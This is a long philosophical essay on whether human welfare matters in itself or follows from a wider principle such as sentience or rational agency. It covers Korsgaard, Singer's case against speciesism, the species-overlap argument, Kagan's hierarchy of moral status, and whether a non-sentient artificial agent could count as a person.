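# Whether human welfare should be a basic value or derived from a more general principle

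## What it means for a value to be basic or derived

Almost everyone thinks that human welfare matters, in that it is good when people's lives go well and bad when they go badly. Philosophers disagree about why. Some hold that being human is itself a reason for concern and needs no further explanation. Others hold that human beings matter because they fall under a more general principle, for example that all suffering is bad or that every rational agent deserves respect. The question belongs to both ethics and metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and what could justify them. A general principle may also cover insects, possible future people and artificial minds, so someone who applies it consistently may find that human interests no longer come first.

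Suppose a fire has trapped a stranger in a building and a passer-by could get them out. One passer-by might save the stranger because the stranger is human, another because the stranger can suffer, and a third because society is more stable when people rescue each other. These reasons would support different choices if the fire had instead trapped a dog, a patient who will never regain consciousness, or a hermit whose death would disturb nobody. Explaining exactly how the reasons differ requires two distinctions, which people often confuse with each other.

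### Means and ends

People value something instrumentally when they want it only as a means to something else, and terminally when they want it for its own sake. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, illustrates the difference with a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her. If he thought it would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish for her to live does not depend on a further result in this way.

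Yudkowsky turns the case into a small decision model. The outcome "sister lives" has a utility of 1 and "sister dies" a utility of 0. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, is therefore 0.9 if the brother treats her and 0.3 if he doesn't, so he treats her. His terminal value is represented in the utilities. Penicillin affects only the probabilities, so he would no longer value it if he stopped believing that it improved her chance of living.

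Other things can outweigh a terminal value without making it instrumental. The brother would let his sister die if saving her somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, but it would be odd to conclude that he had only ever wanted her alive as a means. Yudkowsky handles this by attaching utilities to whole outcomes, so that "sister lives and the Earth is gone" counts as a single, terrible outcome.

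The passer-by who cares only about social stability values the stranger's survival instrumentally. The other two may both value it terminally, and a model like Yudkowsky's would represent them the same way. It would assign 1 to "sister lives" whether the brother cared about her as his sister, as a human being or as a creature that can suffer.

### What explains the value

Those two passers-by explain the value differently. A value is basic if no further principle explains why the thing matters, and derived if a more general principle does. One way to tell is to keep asking "why is that good?" In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), a questioner asks why it is good to help people in need and is told that it meets their needs. Asked what is good about that, the other person says that it brings them pleasure, and the questioner asks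 again. Eventually the only answer left is that it just is good. If the passer-by who cites suffering stops at "suffering just is bad", then the badness of suffering is basic and concern for the stranger is derived. If the passer-by who cites humanity stops at "being human just does matter", then the importance of being human is basic.

A basic value can still rest on some feature of the thing that has it. A hedonist thinks pleasure is good because it is pleasant, without deriving its goodness from the goodness of anything else. Similarly, the human-centred passer-by points to a fact about the stranger. That reason is still basic because no wider principle explains why the fact counts.

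In the classic paper *Two distinctions in goodness*, Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued that philosophers wrongly treat "intrinsic" and "instrumental" as opposites. Instrumental goods contrast with ends, and this distinction concerns how we value things. Intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, contrast with extrinsic goods, which get their value from another source. A thing can therefore be an end and still owe its value to something else.

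Her example comes from Immanuel Kant. People want happiness for its own sake, yet Kant thought it good only when a good will, the will to do what is right, accompanies it. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes several ways the value of happiness might depend on a good will. Happiness might help a good person do their duty, which would make its value instrumental. A good person might instead deserve happiness, or might make it good by choosing it. Langton thinks desert was Kant's main reason, while Korsgaard emphasizes choice. On either account, happiness is an end whose value depends on something else.

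Langton also shows that valuing a thing for the sake of something else need not mean using it. In one example, a man called Rudolph values his wedding ring because of his marriage. He does not value it for itself, and he values it only partly, if at all, for what it brings about.

Korsgaard's contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic value does not exactly match the contrast between basic and derived value. The capacity to suffer belongs to the stranger, so a value that rests on it could count as intrinsic in her sense even though it is derived from a general principle about suffering. Under both contrasts, though, whether someone values the stranger as an end is a separate question from why the stranger is worth valuing.

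Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, found Korsgaard's talk of a "source" of value ambiguous. It may mean the features that make a thing good, or whatever makes those features matter. They compare this to chess, where the position on the board makes a move legal, but only because people have agreed on the rules, and that agreement is not part of the position. The ambiguity matters for any argument that infers "only humans have value" from "humans do all the valuing". Even if every value depends on human attitudes, the feature people respond to could still be suffering, wherever it occurs.

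Some of the best-known examples in this literature are contentious. Korsgaard suggested that a beautifully enamelled frying pan can be good for its own sake because of its role in our lives, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen made a similar suggestion about a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that such objects cannot have this kind of value. The case of the stranger is safer because we can accept that a person can matter for their own sake, and that their capacity to suffer can be the reason, without settling this dispute.

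### Four positions

Together the distinctions allow four positions on why human beings matter.

The passer-by who would rescue the stranger only for the sake of a stable society holds that humans matter only as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* mentions a similar argument about infants, that people who show them no tenderness may help turn them into adults who mistreat others. This is a good reason to be kind to infants, but only for the sake of everyone else.

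A more common position among philosophers is that concern for humans is both terminal and derived. On this view, humans matter for their own sake, but they do so because they have some property, other than being human, that matters under a wider principle. Kant thought this property was autonomy, the capacity to set ends by practical reasoning, and that it gave all rational beings dignity. Peter Singer, who argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them, thinks it is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

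One could also hold that being human is the basic reason for concern, and the only one. Joseph Raz's "humanistic principle", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, comes close. Raz held that anything good or bad is ultimately so because of what it does or could do for human lives and their quality. Read strictly, this means that a dog's pain is bad only through some connection with human life. Jeff McMahan, a critic of such views, reports in *Our Fellow Creatures* that many people reason similarly about killing. They believe it would be seriously wrong to kill any human being to save several others, whatever capacities that human lacks, on the grounds that membership in the species itself confers status.

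Finally, both being human and a wider principle may be basic. Someone who thinks that a dog's pain counts in its own right, and also that the stranger has a claim simply as a human being, holds this position. So does a philosopher who thinks that either sophisticated mental capacities or membership in the human species is enough for the highest moral status. This makes the theory less unified, because a being can qualify through either its psychology or its biology. The label "human-centred view" covers any view that treats being human as a basic reason, whether or not it recognises other basic reasons. Bernard Williams defends one such view in *The Human Prejudice*.

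### A test, and where it misleads

One can find out which position someone holds by asking whether they would still care about the stranger if the supposed ground for concern were missing. Imagining the stranger without sentience is only half of the test, because people who think that only humans matter would give the same answer as people who accept both grounds. To tell these two groups apart, one also has to imagine that the stranger is sentient but not human.

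| Position | Does concern remain for a human whose survival benefits nobody else? | For a human who will never be conscious again? | For a sentient being that is not human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans matter only as means | No | Only if others benefit | Only if others benefit |
| Humans matter because they are sentient | Yes | No | Yes |
| Being human is the only basic reason | Yes | Yes | No |
| Being human and sentience are both basic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

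People who want doctors to keep caring for a permanently unconscious patient may be thinking of the family, or of how neglecting the patient would affect the doctors. Such reasons concern other people and don't show whether the patient matters morally in their own right. The imagined case therefore has to exclude these reasons, and it is hard to be sure that it does.

A concern can also lapse when a feature is lost even if that feature was not its ground. Jonathan Dancy, whom Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss, distinguishes the features that make a thing valuable from the background conditions that allow them to do so. Suppose someone cares about human welfare because it is human. On many accounts, a permanently unconscious patient has no welfare, so this person's concern may lapse when the patient loses sentience. Sentience may have been only a condition for there being welfare to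 care about, not the ground of the concern. The "yes" in the table for such a patient therefore fits concern for human life better than concern for human welfare.

The test can just as easily make a derived value look basic. Some philosophers hold that severely impaired humans have full moral status because they belong to a species whose typical members can reason. These philosophers would still be concerned for an individual who lost the ability to reason, so they seem to treat being human as a basic value. But their principle would also cover impaired members of any other rational species, so the value is derived. The test gives the wrong result because it removes rationality from the individual rather than from the species' typical members.

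G. E. Moore's idea of organic unities, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts, raises a more general difficulty. He thought that consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, although the consciousness and the object have little or none separately. If sentience and humanity combine in this way, removing one shows the value of what is left, but not how much each contributed to the whole.

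Yudkowsky recommends tracing where values come from by asking questions of the form "would you do X if Y?", but warns that misleading dilemmas make this error-prone. Even a flawless result would be a psychological finding about what someone's concern depends on, and would leave open whether it should depend on that.

### Welfare, welfarism and moral status

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, distinguishes the question of what welfare is from related questions. Psychologists may find that marriage and exercise tend to improve people's lives, but a philosopher of welfare wants to know what that improvement consists in. A life can go well for someone without being morally good, since wicked people sometimes prosper. And if some people deserve to do badly, what is worse for them might make the world better.

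Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit in sorting theories of welfare into three kinds, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, only duration and intensity count. Critics object that, on Bentham's view, the life of an oyster that feels very faint pleasure would be better than eighty rich human years if the oyster lived long enough. They also cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user convincing experiences of friendship and achievement without the real things. Many people would refuse to use it. Hedonists answer that intuitions about such strange cases are poor evidence, and some accept that the long oyster life would be better.

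Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when its owner gets what they want. This explains why people are reluctant to plug into the experience machine, where a user who wants to write a novel would only seem to write one. But people also want many things that hardly affect their lives. Heathwood asks the reader to pick a random stranger they will never know and to prefer that this person be free of migraines. It is hard to believe that the reader's life goes better if this preference comes true. Desires can also rest on mistakes, as when someone wants to drink a glass of acid that they think is water. Counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed avoids this problem, but the informed self might want caviar and experimental music that the actual person hates.

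Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The standard objection is that a person might get nothing out of these things. Heathwood imagines a contented carpenter who finds intellectual work hollow, and doubts that studying organic chemistry for its own sake would improve the carpenter's life.

The question of which values are basic and which are derived comes up again within these theories. Two philosophers might agree that enjoyable experiences are what make a life go well but disagree about whether this is because the experiences are pleasant or because people want them. Some objective list theorists derive the whole list from a principle, such as that its items perfect human nature, while others treat each item as basic. The choice of theory also affects who can have welfare at all. Any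 sentient animal can have welfare if it consists of pleasure, but not if it consists of perfecting human nature. Most philosophers who discuss the matter assume that a single account applies to every being whose life can go well or badly, but some, including Korsgaard, think that humans and other animals may need different accounts.

Welfarism, as Bramble defines it in *Welfarism*, is the view that facts about how individuals fare completely settle which possible worlds are better than others. Pure welfarists count only how well off individuals are, while impure welfarists also count such things as whether people deserve their welfare and how equally they share it. Welfarism is attractive because nothing seems to matter without sentient beings, and health, pleasure and peace seem good chiefly because they are good for someone. Korsgaard (2025), in *Natural History of the Good Selections*,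 defends the related thesis that everything good must be good for someone. Against pure welfarism, W. D. Ross compared two universes with equal totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the second the reverse is true. Nearly everyone prefers the first, a preference that impure welfarists can accept but pure welfarists have to explain away. The choice between pure and impure welfarism doesn't settle whose welfare counts. Raz's principle, which refers to human life, is close to a welfarism for humans only, and extending it to everyone else who can fare well or badly gives the general doctrine.

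Moral status is the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, think a being has moral status if its pleasures and pains count toward that total. Others think moral status gives us reasons that may conflict with producing the most welfare, and that ignoring these reasons wrongs the being itself. Many of these philosophers add that moral status comes in degrees, with full moral status at the top. But sentience and rationality also come in degrees, and as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out, a theory then needs to justify how much of the property is enough.

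Unequal treatment does not prove unequal moral status. Singer thinks that death is usually a far greater loss for an adult human than for most animals, and someone who agrees can save the human before the rabbit while giving both the same status. Personal ties do not create moral status either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, a parent has two separate reasons not to kill their child. One comes from being its parent, and the other comes from the child's moral status and would bind any moral agent, including an intelligent Martian. So if being human confers moral status, a Martian outside the burning building has the same kind of reason to help the stranger as a human passer-by. A defender of the human-centred view who finds that implausible is describing loyalty among humans, which may be a good reason to run in but is different from the stranger's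 moral status.

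## Arguments for deriving concern for humans from a wider principle

Philosophers who derive concern for humans from a wider principle explain why anyone has a reason to help a stranger in a burning building by naming a property that the stranger has and that other beings, such as Martians, could have too. Some of their arguments show at most that being human is not the only thing that matters, while others try to show that being human does not matter in itself.

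### Equal interests

Singer (2023), in *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe*, a Polish translation of part of his book *Animal Liberation Now*, argues that equality is a rule for how to treat people: give similar interests the same weight, no matter whose they are. He responds to *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, the philosopher Thomas Taylor's anonymous satire of Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792). Taylor suggested that if the case for equality worked for women, it would also work for dogs and horses, which he took to be absurd. Singer's answer is that equality can't depend on equal abilities, because people differ in intelligence, strength, kindness and even in how much pleasure and pain they can feel. Women can understand an election and dogs can't, which is a good reason to give the vote only to women, but it isn't what makes all humans equal.

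Nothing in that rule mentions humans. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, sets out the step to other animals as follows:

1. Like interests deserve equal consideration.
2. If like interests deserve equal consideration, then so do a human's interest and a non-human's equal interest.
3. Therefore, a human's interest and a non-human's equal interest deserve equal consideration.

Something is in a being's interest if it makes that being's life go better. If Hugh, a human, gains as much welfare from listening to Chopin as Pete, a pig, gains from wallowing in mud, their interests are equal, and anyone who gives Hugh's more weight because he is human is a speciesist. For Singer, weighing interests equally can still mean treating humans and pigs differently. Concern for children requires teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may require only leaving them with other pigs where they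 have food and room to roam. Singer extends this concern to all sentient beings. It covers a mouse, which would suffer if a child kicked it along the road, but not a stone, which has no welfare.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the comparison with racism and sexism. Racists give extra weight to the interests of their own race, and Singer thinks species is as irrelevant as race to how much a pain matters. Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, objected that the facts differ. The claim that women can't benefit from education is false, so it can't justify keeping them out of school, but the same claim about cows is true. Steinbock also argued that humans can take responsibility for what they do. They can help someone simply because they recognise that pain is bad, whoever feels it, whereas nobody can persuade rats to stop biting children. She added that humans want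 to direct their own lives, so slavery is an affront even to a slave whose owner treats them well.

Singer replied that racists' claims about intelligence, even if true, would not justify caring less about anyone's pain, and that we don't give the interests of clever people more weight than those of everyone else. Steinbock answered that intelligence might matter only up to a minimum level. Everyone above that level would count equally, and most animals would fall below it.

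She also questioned Singer's view that a normal human's life can be worth more than an animal's even though their equal suffering counts equally. People need freedom from pain to exercise the capacities that make their lives valuable, so she thought anyone who valued their lives more should also regard their suffering as worse. Singer could accept part of this, because pain that stops someone from thinking or working harms them beyond the pain itself, and equal consideration would count that further harm. But if a human and a dog suffer equally for a minute and neither loses anything else, her argument gives no reason to help the human first.

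If Steinbock is right, concern for humans is still derived from a wider principle. She thinks humans come first because they have certain capacities, and she allows that chimpanzees who have learned a language might have one of them. Her disagreement with Singer is about which property matters.

Shelly Kagan raised a different problem, which Jaquet reconstructs as a dilemma about the word "like" in the first premise. If two interests are alike when they make the same difference to welfare, the premise seems false. Kagan imagines two equally miserable prisoners, one innocent and the other guilty of a horrible crime, and many people think that the innocent prisoner's misery matters more. If two interests are instead alike when they resemble each other in every morally relevant way, speciesists can accept the first premise but will reject the second, because they think that species is morally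 relevant.

Singer chose the first reading and replied that his principle can justify punishing the guilty because punishment deters crime. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, since the intuition is about how much deserved suffering matters, whether or not punishment is useful. Most people also give extra weight to the interests of their own children and of those who are worse off. The first premise also assumes what speciesists deny. A rule of equal consideration for human interests would explain human equality just as well.

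Jaquet proposes a narrower premise, that we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of beings that differ only in merely biological ways. A merely biological property is a bodily feature that implies nothing about the mind, such as skin colour or sex. Jaquet counts species as merely biological too, because some humans have severe cognitive impairments, so being human does not guarantee any particular psychology. The two prisoners are not a counterexample to this premise, because guilt depends on what people intended and did and so is not a merely biological difference.

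Parenthood is a harder case because it is partly biological. Jaquet imagines that Jim, who is infertile, steals Sam's sperm and uses it to have a child with Pam. Intuitively, Jim has special duties to the child and Sam does not. It also seems wrong for parents to favour a biological child over an adopted one merely because of the biological tie. Jaquet infers that the social side of parenthood is what matters. Age is similar. If surgeons could put a twenty-year-old's mind into a ten-year-old's body, we should let the resulting person vote.

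Some defenders of human priority say that being human is a social property, that of belonging to the human community. Jaquet replies that some humans live in isolation from any community, so not all members of the species have this property. A defender could also insist that species is the only merely biological property that matters morally. Jaquet's argument can't rule this out, because it generalises from other biological properties to species. It does make species look like a special exception, for which one would expect a reason. But giving a reason would mean deriving the importance of being human from something else, and someone who thinks that importance is basic will say that no reason is needed.

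Critics of speciesism often call it a prejudice, but Director (2020) argues in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* that they should stop. On Director's account, a belief is prejudiced if the person who holds it is irrational, dismisses the evidence and has bad motives. Yet capable, well-read and sincere philosophers disagree about speciesism, and someone who recognises an opponent as their equal in these respects can't consistently accuse that opponent of prejudice. Director does not defend speciesism itself, and equally careful people can still be wrong. The argument also doesn't affect Singer's main complaint, which he put to Kagan, that speciesism is wrong because it violates equal consideration, however well the speciesist reasons.

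### Species overlap

Steinbock's minimum level of intelligence has an awkward consequence, because some humans fall below it. This is the basis of a second argument:

1. If a mental capacity justifies ranking every human above every other animal, then all humans have it and no other animal does.
2. No mental capacity is like this.
3. Therefore, no mental capacity justifies ranking every human above every other animal.

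Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Babies usually grow up, but some humans have genetic conditions or brain injuries that permanently leave them with less cognitive ability than some animals.

Someone who bases moral status on intelligence can accept that humans with less intelligence than some animals deserve less concern than other humans. Kevin Donaghy, whom Steinbock discusses, said that killing a normally intelligent human is far more serious than killing one with less intelligence than an adult pig. Steinbock thought that this avoided the difficult comparison between the less intelligent human and the pig. If intelligence confers status, the pig should rank higher, and she doubted that even Donaghy believed this.

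Her own theory derives concern for most humans from their capacities, but relies on sympathy for the rest. She doubted that anyone could find a morally relevant difference that would justify experimenting on a chimpanzee rather than on a human with less capacity for reasoning and responsibility. But humans with severe impairments depend on our care, and we can think "that could have been me" about them in a way that we can't about a monkey. She admitted that her horror at experimenting on these humans might not be a moral emotion.

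Other philosophers reject the first premise. Stanley Benn proposed treating individuals according to what is normal for their species, so an impaired human would be treated on the basis of typical human abilities. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer notes that advocates of natural law ethics commonly defend such a view. James Rachels and Jeff McMahan oppose it with what Rachels called moral individualism, the view that how we should treat an individual depends on its own characteristics, not its group's.

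Kagan's *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* illustrates the appeal of moral individualism with a golden retriever that takes a "supervitamin", begins to discuss its plans for next summer and writes poetry. It would be strange to deny the retriever the status of a person because most dogs can't do these things. But if the limits of typical dogs don't lower the retriever's status, it is unclear why the abilities of typical humans should raise the status of humans who lack them. Defenders of the species norm can say that either the individual's abilities or the species' typical abilities are enough for that status, but they then need to explain why the norm only raises status.

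Few people seem to reason from species norms in practice. Singer cites studies by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022). When participants had to choose between helping a human and helping a chimpanzee, 66% chose the human even after learning that the chimpanzee had more advanced mental capacities. The typical capacities of the species had no significant effect on their choices. Singer acknowledges that these findings do not settle whether species norms ought to matter.

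The finding suggests that people's preference for humans doesn't rest on the capacities they mention when they defend it. One would expect this if the preference were a bias, but also if people regarded being human as a basic reason for concern. The overlap argument works against those who justify human priority by a capacity, which people who hold the basic view don't do. Even where it works, it reveals an inconsistency without showing how to resolve it, since one could care more about pigs or less about some humans. Singer's principle favours caring more about pigs, because it makes the pig's pain important without making anyone else's pain less so.

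### Imagined non-humans

In Eando Binder's story *The Teacher from Mars*, pupils on Earth torment their Martian teacher. Rachels, whom Jaquet quotes, stresses that the teacher is psychologically just like a human, with the same intelligence, sensitivity and cares, and differs only in body. Rachels says this difference surely does not justify treating the teacher with less respect. If the teacher matters as much as we do, something other than being human can confer full moral status. The obvious candidate is the teacher's psychology, which could also explain the status of ordinary humans, since they share it.

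This is a serious problem for what *Against "Humanism"* calls necessary humanism, the view that only biological humans could possibly be moral persons. It is a much smaller problem for those who think that being human and having a certain psychology are both basic reasons for concern. They can agree that the teacher has full moral status and add that humans have a second claim to it.

Supporters of a wider principle reply that the second claim is unnecessary, because psychology already accounts for the moral status of the teacher and of almost every other human. Being human would make a difference only for humans who lack the relevant psychology, such as those with very severe impairments. This reply will persuade people who are willing to be guided by the theory in such cases, but people who feel sure that every human has full moral status will think the second claim is needed to include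 these humans.

The example also doesn't show which property matters morally. The teacher can suffer, make plans, act on moral reasons and pursue a conception of a good life, so Singer and Kant would both include the teacher in the moral community. Testing one principle against the other requires a stranger Martian, perhaps one who reasons brilliantly but feels nothing, or one who feels intensely but can't plan. It is much harder to be confident about those cases. Bernard Williams used another story about aliens to defend loyalty to humans.

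Imagined non-humans may also not be our equals. Kagan thinks that greater psychological capacities generally bring higher moral status, and he accepts that "superior beings" could therefore count for more than we do. He finds this humbling but not unacceptable. A human-centred view would not imply that such beings count for more.

### The record of moral change

The arguments so far rely on judgments about cases, and someone might trust the judgment that humans come first more than the judgment about the Martian. Karnofsky, in *Future-proof ethics*, gives a reason to distrust both. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out that people who relied on the moral common sense of their time accepted slavery, wife-beating and the execution of gay people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

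1. Moral intuitions have often gone badly wrong because of self-interest, conformity, disgust at people who are different, and confusion about complicated situations.
2. Today's intuitions come from the same sources, so they probably contain similar mistakes.
3. We can examine a few general principles more thoroughly than a large number of separate intuitions, and choose those that seem least likely to reflect such distortions.
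4. We are therefore more likely to make decisions that still look right after further moral progress if we derive our views from a few such principles.

Karnofsky compares this with physics. People can guess fairly well how a vase will fall from a desk, but the law of gravitation gives much better predictions in unfamiliar situations. He also compares it with the legal system, where written rules limit the influence of a judge's moods and biases.

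His preferred principles are sentientism, which holds that any being that can feel pleasure or suffering matters morally, and a "thin" utilitarianism, which requires consistent weights for comparing any two benefits or harms. He derives thin utilitarianism from the idea that ethics should be about the needs and wants of others, using a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. As evidence that such an ethics can be ahead of its time, he cites Bentham (1747–1832), who called for equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery, the decriminalisation of homosexual acts and the protection of animals.

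Readers of the essay objected that anyone who judges the past by their own values will find that morality has moved toward those values. A person from 1400 who saw the present might call the same changes a decline. To call them progress, one already has to trust some present moral judgments, including the intuition that lynching is horrible. Karnofsky calls himself a "moral quasi-realist", who looks for the principles we would accept if we were more thoughtful and informed. This gives him a standard other than agreement with the present, but one still has to show that past changes came from better thinking.

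One reader objected that the moral circle has narrowed in some respects, because many people no longer give weight to ancestors, ghosts or sacred animals. Another answered that we stopped worrying about ghosts because we learned there aren't any. That seems right, but it means some changes in the circle reflect new factual beliefs and provide little evidence about which moral principles will last.

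Bentham may also be a selectively remembered example, since we remember the reformers whose causes won. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen was also a utilitarian, but he attacked John Stuart Mill's defence of women's rights. A systematic ethics can preserve an error as easily as remove one. Roman Catholicism has derived its moral teaching from general doctrines for centuries, and its critics don't think this makes it future-proof.

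Most of Karnofsky's historical examples pose a further difficulty for extending moral concern beyond humanity. The abolition of slavery and votes for women gave more humans rights. The principle that every human counts explains these changes as well as sentientism does, so someone extrapolating from them could stop at humans. Laws against cruelty to animals fit sentientism better, but Karnofsky describes the present treatment of farm animals as horrible, so that part of the trend has not gone far.

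The remaining argument is for caution about convenient beliefs. Humans benefit from the view that humans come first, and many past groups held equally convenient views about themselves. Karnofsky compromises between the systematic approach and common sense, and he keeps personal rules against deception and breaking promises that he does not derive from utilitarianism.

### Useful rules that seem basic

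Many people feel that human beings matter simply as human beings. If a wider principle is correct, an argument by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng could explain this feeling. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (1990), Ng argues that most objections to utilitarianism confuse useful rules with basic values. For example, people say that free speech matters in itself, but Ng expects that most of them would end up talking about welfare if someone kept asking them why. He adds that people who first accept a rule for its benefits tend to come to value it for its own sake.

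Priority for humans could have a similar history. We usually know better what other humans need, and they can tell us when we get it wrong. Kagan describes how a wider principle might support treating species as important in practice. Moral rules have to suit people with limited knowledge and motivation, who can't investigate the psychology of every animal they meet. The best rules might therefore assign status by species in ordinary circumstances, with exceptions for obvious cases like the talking retriever. They might also give most people with severe impairments the same status as everyone else, because we are bad at judging who falls just short of being a person, and we may be unable to follow a harsher rule. Someone who grew up with such rules could easily come to feel that being human mattered in itself.

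Ng's tests for a basic value are less convincing than his diagnosis. In one, the Devil offers each person ten extra years of life for becoming sterile. If everyone accepts, humanity dies out within about a century. Ng thinks that anyone who would forbid these contracts must admit that freedom of contract was never a basic value. But a basic value need not be absolute. Someone can value freedom for its own sake and still restrict it to prevent extinction, just as the brother in Yudkowsky's example would let his sister die to save the Earth.

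The explanation does weaken the evidence from intuition, because if people would feel that humanity matters in itself whether or not it does, the feeling alone can't settle the issue. The same is true of the feeling that welfare is basic, which evolution or upbringing could also explain. Ng accepts that factual arguments can't by themselves disprove a basic value.

### Choosing a principle

Someone persuaded by these arguments still has to decide which principle to derive concern for humans from.

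Singer, Karnofsky and Ng choose sentience as the wider principle. Its appeal is that pain seems bad because of how it feels, regardless of the sufferer's species or intelligence. Ng argues for it by imagining a world whose inhabitants can perceive things but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks nothing in that world would matter morally, and infers that only effects on feelings ultimately matter in ours. This inference needs another assumption, because feelings might be necessary for anything to matter without being the only thing that matters. Similarly, sentience might be necessary for a being to have welfare without being the reason for our concern.

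Preference views give weight to what beings want. This often comes to the same thing, but Ng points out that people may want what will not make them happy, because they are mistaken, because they are irrational or because they care about others. A soldier who volunteers for a fatal mission to save his country is not maximising his own welfare. Ng writes the preferences of a person *k* as

*u*ₖ = *w*ₖ + *a* × (the sum of everyone else's welfare),

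where *w*ₖ is the person's own welfare and *a* lies between 0 and 1. If society adds up preferences of this sort, it counts welfare more than once. Suppose that three friends each give Ann's welfare half as much weight as their own, while nobody cares about Bob. Adding up preferences would then count Ann's welfare two and a half times and Bob's once. Ng concludes that society should add up welfare instead. A defender of the preference view could exclude preferences about other people, though the soldier might protest that these are the ones he cares about most.

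On the preference view, a being could also count morally without feeling anything, if having goals is enough for having preferences. Kagan accepts that beings without sentience can have interests, but DeGrazia thinks Kagan reaches this conclusion too quickly.

Kant based moral status on rational agency, which he thought animals lack, so he held that our duties concerning them were duties to human beings. He thought cruelty to a dog was wrong because it dulled the sympathy we owe to people. Korsgaard later argued that consistency requires Kantians to treat animals as ends too, even though animals can't help make moral laws or have duties to us. Her reason was that when we choose a goal, we usually treat what is good for us as worth pursuing, and in doing so we claim to matter as beings for whom things can be good or bad, which animals are too. Her view is close to Singer's about which animals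 matter but differs about what we owe them, because a Kantian will not simply add up the welfare of separate individuals.

Kagan holds that the features underlying moral status come in degrees and that beings with more of them should normally count for more, so a human counts for more than a dog and a dog for more than a fish. One way to apply this is to multiply welfare by status. If a dog had a status of 0.4 and a human a status of 1, a pain that reduced each one's welfare by ten units would count as four for the dog and ten for the human. Kagan does not endorse any such figures. He expects the best rules to include about half a dozen levels of status, with a single level for all ordinary adult humans, so that small differences in intelligence between people would not affect their status. He also calls our present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and insists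 that their lower status does not excuse it.

To explain the status of humans with severe impairments, Kagan adds that it matters whether a being could have been a person, which he calls modal personhood. A man whose brain never developed normally could have been a person, but a pig with the same mental capacities could not, so the man has a higher status.

McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, argues that Kagan's view gives special status to fewer people than it seems to. McMahan believes that each of us is essentially a conscious mind. Most people with severe impairments lost the physical basis for being persons before they became conscious, so he concludes that the individuals who now exist never could have been persons. Kagan's definition also leaves out those who can still become persons. It would give special status to an infant born without most of its brain, who could have been a person,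 but not to a healthy infant, who probably will be one. If the definition included potential persons, a late foetus might matter more than an adult with severe impairments. Dogs might also qualify if scientists could gradually enhance a dog's brain until the dog became a person, and the theory would then no longer explain what is special about humans.

DeGrazia doubts that modal facts matter, comparing them to a missed field goal, where we don't award points because the kicker might have scored. A more basic objection to the whole hierarchy is that if pain is bad because of how unpleasant it is, the sufferer's ability to reason seems no more relevant than their species. Kagan replies that a hierarchy fits our judgments better overall, but Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, argues that intuition supports it less than one might suppose.

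In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an artificial agent that reasons and pursues goals but feels nothing could in principle be a person. They rely on John Rawls's view that a full and equal member of society needs two "moral powers", a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. In their view, neither power requires sentience. They also think that sentience is the wrong basis for human dignity, since shrimp are sentient too.

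Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe that any current AI system has the two powers, or that the powers will appear without deliberate design. If someone did build an agent with them, one could add sentience to Rawls's conception, abandon the conception, give artificial persons the same rights as humans, or accept them as persons and work out afresh what such different persons would owe one another. They tentatively favour the last option. A sentientist would answer that nothing can go well or badly for an agent that feels nothing, so there is nothing to protect. The disagreement about Ng's world without feelings is the same.

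The table compares the principles. In it, the alien has the psychology of the teacher from Mars, and the artificial agent has the two moral powers but no feelings.

| Principle | Adult human | Infant | Dog | Ant | Alien | Non-sentient artificial agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience (Singer) | Counts | Counts equally | Counts equally | Counts only if it can feel | Counts equally | Does not count |
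| Satisfaction of preferences | Counts | Counts, but has few preferences about its future | Counts | Counts only if it has preferences | Counts | Counts if goals without feelings are preferences |
| Rational agency (Kant) | Full status | Full status only through what it will become | No status of its own | No status of its own | Full status | Full status if the two moral powers are enough |
| Rational agency as Korsgaard extends it | An end in itself | An end in itself | An end in itself, without duties | An end only if things can be good or bad for it | An end in itself | Disputed, since it can reason but may have no good of its own |
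| Personhood, actual or possible (Kagan) | Full status | Higher status than an animal with a similar mind | Lower status | Lowest level, if it counts at all | Full status, or higher if its capacities exceed ours | May count, since interests need not involve feelings |

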